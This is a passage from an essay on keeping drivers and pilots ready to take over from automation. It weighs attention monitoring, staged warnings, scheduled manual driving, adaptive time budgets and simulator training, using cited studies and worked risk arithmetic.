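Stricter monitoring would catch more of these lapses, but it would also annoy more drivers who are paying attention. Suppose a driver is inattentive for 1 minute in 100, and the system catches 90% of those minutes but wrongly flags 2% of the attentive ones. Over 100 minutes, it would average 0.9 correct alerts and almost 2 false ones. Drivers who learn that about two in three alerts are wrong may start to ignore them or look for ways to defeat the camera.

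A passenger can also help a driver stay ready to take over. In a simulator study of 17 motorists, passengers helped drivers stay awake and decide when to take control, but also distracted them with conversation and films, according to Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *How Will Drivers and Passengers Interact in Future Automated Vehicles?* (2024).

**Staged warnings** tell the driver to get ready before telling them to take over. The best evidence for them is indirect. Drivers coped well with early requests on Pipkorn's test track, and Pampel and colleagues found that longer notice helped drivers get back up to speed. Berger and colleagues summarise earlier work in which drivers' eye movements suggested that they understood the situation better when the request explained the hazard.

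Earlier warnings are less reliable because the car has to issue them when a takeover is less certain. If it issued the first warning whenever the chance of a takeover was 1 in 5, no takeover would follow four out of five warnings. Each warning would also interrupt the driver's film or work, which drivers buy conditional automation to be able to enjoy or do.

**Scheduled spells of manual control** would give drivers regular practice and break up long periods of automation. Bourrelly and colleagues recommend this without having tested it, and every planned handover carries some risk of its own. The schedule makes a journey safer only if:

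*n* × *p* < *q* × *d*

Here *n* is the number of extra handovers per journey, and *p* is the added crash risk of each one, including the manual driving that follows. *q* is the chance that the journey includes an urgent takeover, and *d* is how much the schedule reduces the crash risk in that takeover. Suppose a car hands over five extra times, each with an added risk of 1 in a million. If 1 journey in 1,000 includes an urgent takeover, and the schedule cuts the crash risk in that takeover from 1% to 0.5%, both sides equal 5 in a million and the driver gains nothing. The schedule would help more on routes where urgent takeovers are common, but carmakers should hesitate to offer the system on those routes.

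**Adaptive time budgets** would give more time to drivers who are slow to take over. Wan and colleagues found that eye measurements can help identify these drivers, but if the car has already detected an obstacle, it can give them more time only by slowing down.

Slowing the car can give the driver useful extra time. At 130 km/h, a car would reach an obstacle 361 metres away in 10 seconds. If it slowed gently to 80 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, it would take about 14 seconds. But the car would then be a hazard, travelling 50 km/h slower than the traffic behind it, and a system that wrongly classified an alert driver as slow would create that hazard unnecessarily.

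### From announced to unannounced takeovers

Practice with takeover requests teaches drivers to respond to them, but it may not prepare drivers for a silent failure, when the car makes no request. The driver must then notice the problem and believe that the car will not deal with it, and a driver can answer many requests without practising either. The driver in the San Antonio crash, for example, had responded quickly to the car's prompts earlier in the trip but not to the stationary Honda.

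Announced practice could make silent failures more dangerous. Each timely request is evidence that the car can detect its limits, so a driver who has had many of them has more reason to wait for the next. But some of the practised skills should carry over. A driver who has learned to switch off the automation and steady the car will do that part faster once they realise they need to take over.

The pilot experiments suggest that practice will most likely transfer only partially. Casner, Geven and Williams found that knowing the right response was not enough when the emergency looked unfamiliar, and varied practice helped only with failures that worked on the same principles as those practiced. There is less evidence from drivers. A direct test would give two groups the same number of takeovers, all announced for one group and some unannounced for the other, then expose both to a new kind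 of silent failure. It should also count the people who never respond.

### Practising in service or in a simulator

Practising in service gives up some of the safety that automation provides. A pilot who hand-flies an approach is usually less precise than the autopilot and has less attention left for other tasks. In the IATA survey, 82% of respondents said that hand-flying affected coordination between the pilots, and many mentioned a heavier workload for the monitoring pilot.

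The best reply is that pilots can choose when to fly by hand. They can practise in clear weather and quiet airspace, when both pilots are rested, and switch the autopilot back on if the workload rises. Many respondents also reported no unstable approaches from hand-flying in the previous five years, although this is weaker evidence than it seems because some of them hardly ever flew by hand. EASA's proposal to track deviations would let an airline check how hand-flying affects its own flights. The more serious weakness is that calm conditions let pilots practise controlling the aircraft but give them hardly any practice at working out what has gone wrong.

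Simulators can reproduce a blocked airspeed probe at 35,000 feet without endangering anyone, but pilots arrive expecting something to fail and often know what. About 48% of respondents disagreed that simulator training could make up for a lack of hand-flying in service, while 34% agreed. Several pointed out that a simulator does not feel like the aircraft and that mistakes in it have no real consequences.

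Defenders of simulators can argue that the syllabus, rather than the machine, makes training predictable. In the trial of varied practice, instructors changed only what they announced and how they arranged the exercises, and far more pilots landed safely. But pilots told IATA that mandatory items already fill most sessions, so to add varied practice, an airline would have to pay for longer sessions or persuade its regulator to drop some familiar drills. Unpredictable exercises are also harder to grade consistently, which matters when a pilot's licence depends on the result.

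If handling and diagnosis are separate abilities, pilots need both ordinary flights, which maintain handling, and varied simulator sessions, which maintain diagnosis. Most drivers get plenty of handling practice from ordinary driving but no recurrent training, and no carmaker could responsibly stage a silent failure on a public road. A short simulator session when someone buys the car could show them what such a failure looks like, though it would have to prepare them for one that might not happen for years.
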